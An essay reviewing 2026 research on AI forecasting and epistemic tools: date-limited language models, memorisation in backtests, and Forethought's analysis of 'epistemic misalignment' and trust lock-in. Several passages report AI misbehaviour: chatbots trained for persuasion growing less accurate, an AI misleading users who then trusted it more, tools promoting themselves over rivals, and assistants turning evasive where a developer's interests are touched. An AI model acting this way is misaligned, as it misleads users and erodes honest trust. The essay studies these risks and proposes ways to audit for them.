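*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models and found that telling an ordinary model to forget isn't enough. A model may also remember more than its users realise. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth that quarter had been above 2%. Six of seven modern models did better than a model that could not have known the answer. But the researchers couldn't tell whether this memory improved the models' economic forecasts, because any improvement was only a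 few percent and their test could reliably detect only gains of about 9 to 13%. A backtest might therefore show no sign of memory even if the model was partly remembering.

Finnveden worried that training on text in date order might weaken a model. Small experiments are fairly reassuring. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorting their forecasting questions by date and shuffling them, though they tested this only in the last stage of training. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models on web text in date order and saved a version at the end of each year's text from 2013 to 2024. They conclude that this sacrifices very little performance. But their best model averaged 58.1% on seven standard tests, compared with 69.2% for an ordinary model of the same size. After further training, it also followed only about 31%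 of simple instructions about things like length and format, so it would probably struggle to follow a page of forecasting advice.

Models limited to older text are even harder to make. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. Software misreads old print so often that models learn only 30% as efficiently from its raw transcripts as from human ones. Newer AI transcribers are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts. Some later text also got past the filters, so the model knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

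Levine and colleagues measured the model's surprise at short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Surprise is only a rough measure of foresight, because unfamiliar words can raise it even when the event was predictable. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) still lists forecasting from the past as future work. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text were best at judging which answers fitted their period, but much worse than commercial models at writing such answers.

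Nobody seems to have run the experiment Finnveden wanted, with a capable model and long-range questions. Kelly and colleagues' 2013 model could in principle forecast 2023, but a method that helps such a weak model may not help a strong one. Investors want models with recent cutoffs to test trading strategies honestly, and one of Kelly's co-authors works at an investment firm. Models whose training data stops in 1930 have fewer obvious customers, so by Finnveden's rules they are the better use of charitable money. Coefficient Giving and Anthropic supported talkie, one such model.

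### What becomes scarce

AI already writes most of the leading AI companies' code. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens to AI reasoning tools when AI also does most of the research and development. Anyone who can pay for enough computing power could then build a strong tool quickly. The scarce inputs would become computing power, ground truth, and people's willingness to use and trust the tool.

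Ground truth becomes relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose a project spends $90,000 on development and $10,000 on people who judge the results. If AI cuts the development cost by 90%, the judges' share of the budget rises from 10% to 53%. Developers will be tempted to replace the judges with AI too, but then somebody has to check the AI judges.

Forethought applies this argument to three cases. Forecasting is the easiest, because forecasts can be checked against events and a good record helps win users. Forethought suggests that date-limited models may be the most useful investment in forecasting. A trusted forecast could eventually change what it predicts, for example by starting a run on a bank, but this would not matter much unless forecasters were trusted far more than they are now.

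Forethought's main worry about tools that track misinformation is misplaced trust. Building a good tool now takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible people tend to have more of. If computing power can replace these, careless or dishonest groups will find it easier to compete. One company already has a lot of control on X, where the platform's owner runs the largest AI note writer, although users still have to approve the notes.

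The hardest case is conceptual research, such as philosophy, where people struggle to tell a real clarification from one that merely feels satisfying. Forethought gives the example of digital minds, where bad reasoning could lead people to hand over the universe to AI systems that aren't conscious, or to mistreat ones that are.

### Tools that steer people without anyone noticing

Forethought calls one of the two main dangers it identifies "epistemic misalignment", in which a tool gradually leads people away from the truth and they don't notice. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers may train the tool on an imperfect proxy for truth, such as whether users find an answer helpful.

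Suppose raters score an argument on its soundness plus its charm. The two are independent and follow bell curves, but the standard deviation of charm is three times that of soundness. Arguments that score ten points above average will then be, on average, only one point sounder than the average argument. Choosing the best-rated arguments still improves soundness a little, but people who go by the ratings will think it improves ten times as much as it does. If making arguments more charming makes them less sound, the arguments may get worse while their ratings rise. Something like this happened when Hackenburg and colleagues trained chatbots to be more persuasive and made them less accurate.

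Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators could catch this by asking pairs of similar questions, only one of which touches on the developer's interests, and seeing whether the AI is more evasive on that one. They could also check whether the AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences, or test whether people answer questions better or worse after discussing related topics with it. The last test is the most direct, but it works only where evaluators know the right answers.

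For disputed subjects, he proposes that groups with different politics each train their own truth-seeking AI and check whether the systems' answers agree. This could expose a deliberate slant. It would be less likely to reveal mistakes that everyone shares because, as Levine and colleagues point out, modern models were all trained directly or indirectly on the web.

Forethought also recommends looking for a form of self-play that would reliably lead towards the truth. In self-play, an AI improves by competing or working with copies of itself. Training on debates about ethics would still need a judge, because no rules determine the winner as they do in chess, and the judge's errors might shrink or grow from one round to the next. Forethought says it has no clear picture of a solution.

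One reader of *AI for AI for Epistemics* objected that only progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it works, could justify high confidence that the problem was solved. The reader feared that AI companies might see a list of partial remedies and push ahead without realising how much risk remained. One author replied that they were trying to help at the margin, and that even solving metaphilosophy might not be enough, because many people may not care about doing philosophy well. Both points seem right, but the reply means that nobody should treat these remedies as a reason to build conceptual research tools faster.

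### Does early adoption make bad tools harder to replace?

The other main danger Forethought describes is "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve it and are hard to persuade to leave. Somebody might design the tool to spread their own agenda, but Forethought thinks a more likely cause is a mediocre early product, especially one that recommends itself and talks down its rivals. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants' trust in an AI rose more after it had misled them than after it had argued against a conspiracy theory, which suggests that users won't always notice when a tool doesn't deserve their trust.

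The main remedy is to make tools open enough for outsiders to audit how they work and what they do. This should help with a fact-checker, because an auditor can follow its sources and look for errors that favour one side. It helps less with conceptual research, where an auditor can see every step of an argument and still be unable to tell whether the conclusion is true. Audits also only protect people who hear about them and can switch to something better.

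Forethought wants the tools to be built by organisations whose incentives match the public interest, but these organisations often lack money. As a compromise, they could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which should cost less and would put pressure on larger companies. Evaluation fits Finnveden's rules well, because a company has little reason to pay for a test that might embarrass it, and evaluators will have more to do as tools multiply.

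The article also recommends getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they aren't very good yet. That seems to conflict with its concern about mediocre products. Forethought replies that some tool will come first anyway, and that if everyone who worries about misplaced trust holds back, it will come from less careful people.

Whether the reply works depends on how an early launch affects people's ability to switch. Suppose the first popular tool has a 50% chance of becoming entrenched, and the chance that it is untrustworthy is 60% if careful developers wait and 40% if they compete. Competing then lowers the chance of an entrenched, untrustworthy tool from 30% to 20%. But if the rush to be first also leads people to form habits before anyone can compare the tools, the chance of entrenchment might rise to 80%. The chance of an entrenched, untrustworthy tool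 would then be 32%, slightly worse than if the careful developers had waited. These numbers are invented, and Forethought gives no examples of past tools that could be used to estimate real ones.

Early adoption looks fairly safe in forecasting. Metaculus publishes scores, and most developers in its surveys had moved to the newest leading models, so a bad forecaster is unlikely to stay in use for long. A fact-checker should probably launch early only if outsiders can audit it from the start. Waiting makes more sense for conceptual research tools, which Forethought itself fears people will adopt before anyone can tell whether they help.

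### What a general assistant already replaces

The table compares some small projects from 2024 and 2025 with what a good general assistant can do at the end of 2026. The comparisons are judgments rather than test results, because hardly anyone has directly compared such tools with an ordinary assistant.

| Project | What a general assistant can do | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|
| SquiggleAI | Turn a description into a numerical model and run it | Someone who knows whether the assumptions are sensible |
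| Deep Future | Research a field and draft several scenarios | The practice that staff get from planning themselves |
| The first note-writing bot for X | Check a post and draft a correction | Access to X, and ratings from people who disagree |
| FutureSearch's question writer | Write many of the questions and look up the answers | A human check on a sample of them |
| ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments | Write questions and enter forecasts | New human forecasts and unresolved events |
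| *DeliberationBench* | Run the conversations and analyse the data | Thousands of participants and the original citizen polls |

SquiggleAI and Deep Future look the most replaceable, because most of their value came from instructions that guided a language model through a task. Specialised forecasting bots still have a lead, but in November 2026 Alexander estimated it at only about six months. They may still have been worth funding if they showed people what was possible or trained developers who went on to other work.

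The benchmarks and tournaments keep more of their value. AI can make them cheaper to run, but it can't supply the human forecasts or make events happen sooner. For example, more programming would not have given ForecastBench the recent superforecaster predictions it lacked.

Forethought likewise recommends collecting data that takes human time to produce, such as people's judgments of what makes a decision wise, or recordings of researchers discussing their work. Finnveden adds that experiments on how AI advice affects people's judgment are especially urgent, because researchers can't run them later on old questions, as they might with a model trained only on data up to a certain date. For example, researchers who want to know how today's assistants affect people's forecasts for 2027 have to collect those forecasts before the outcomes are known.
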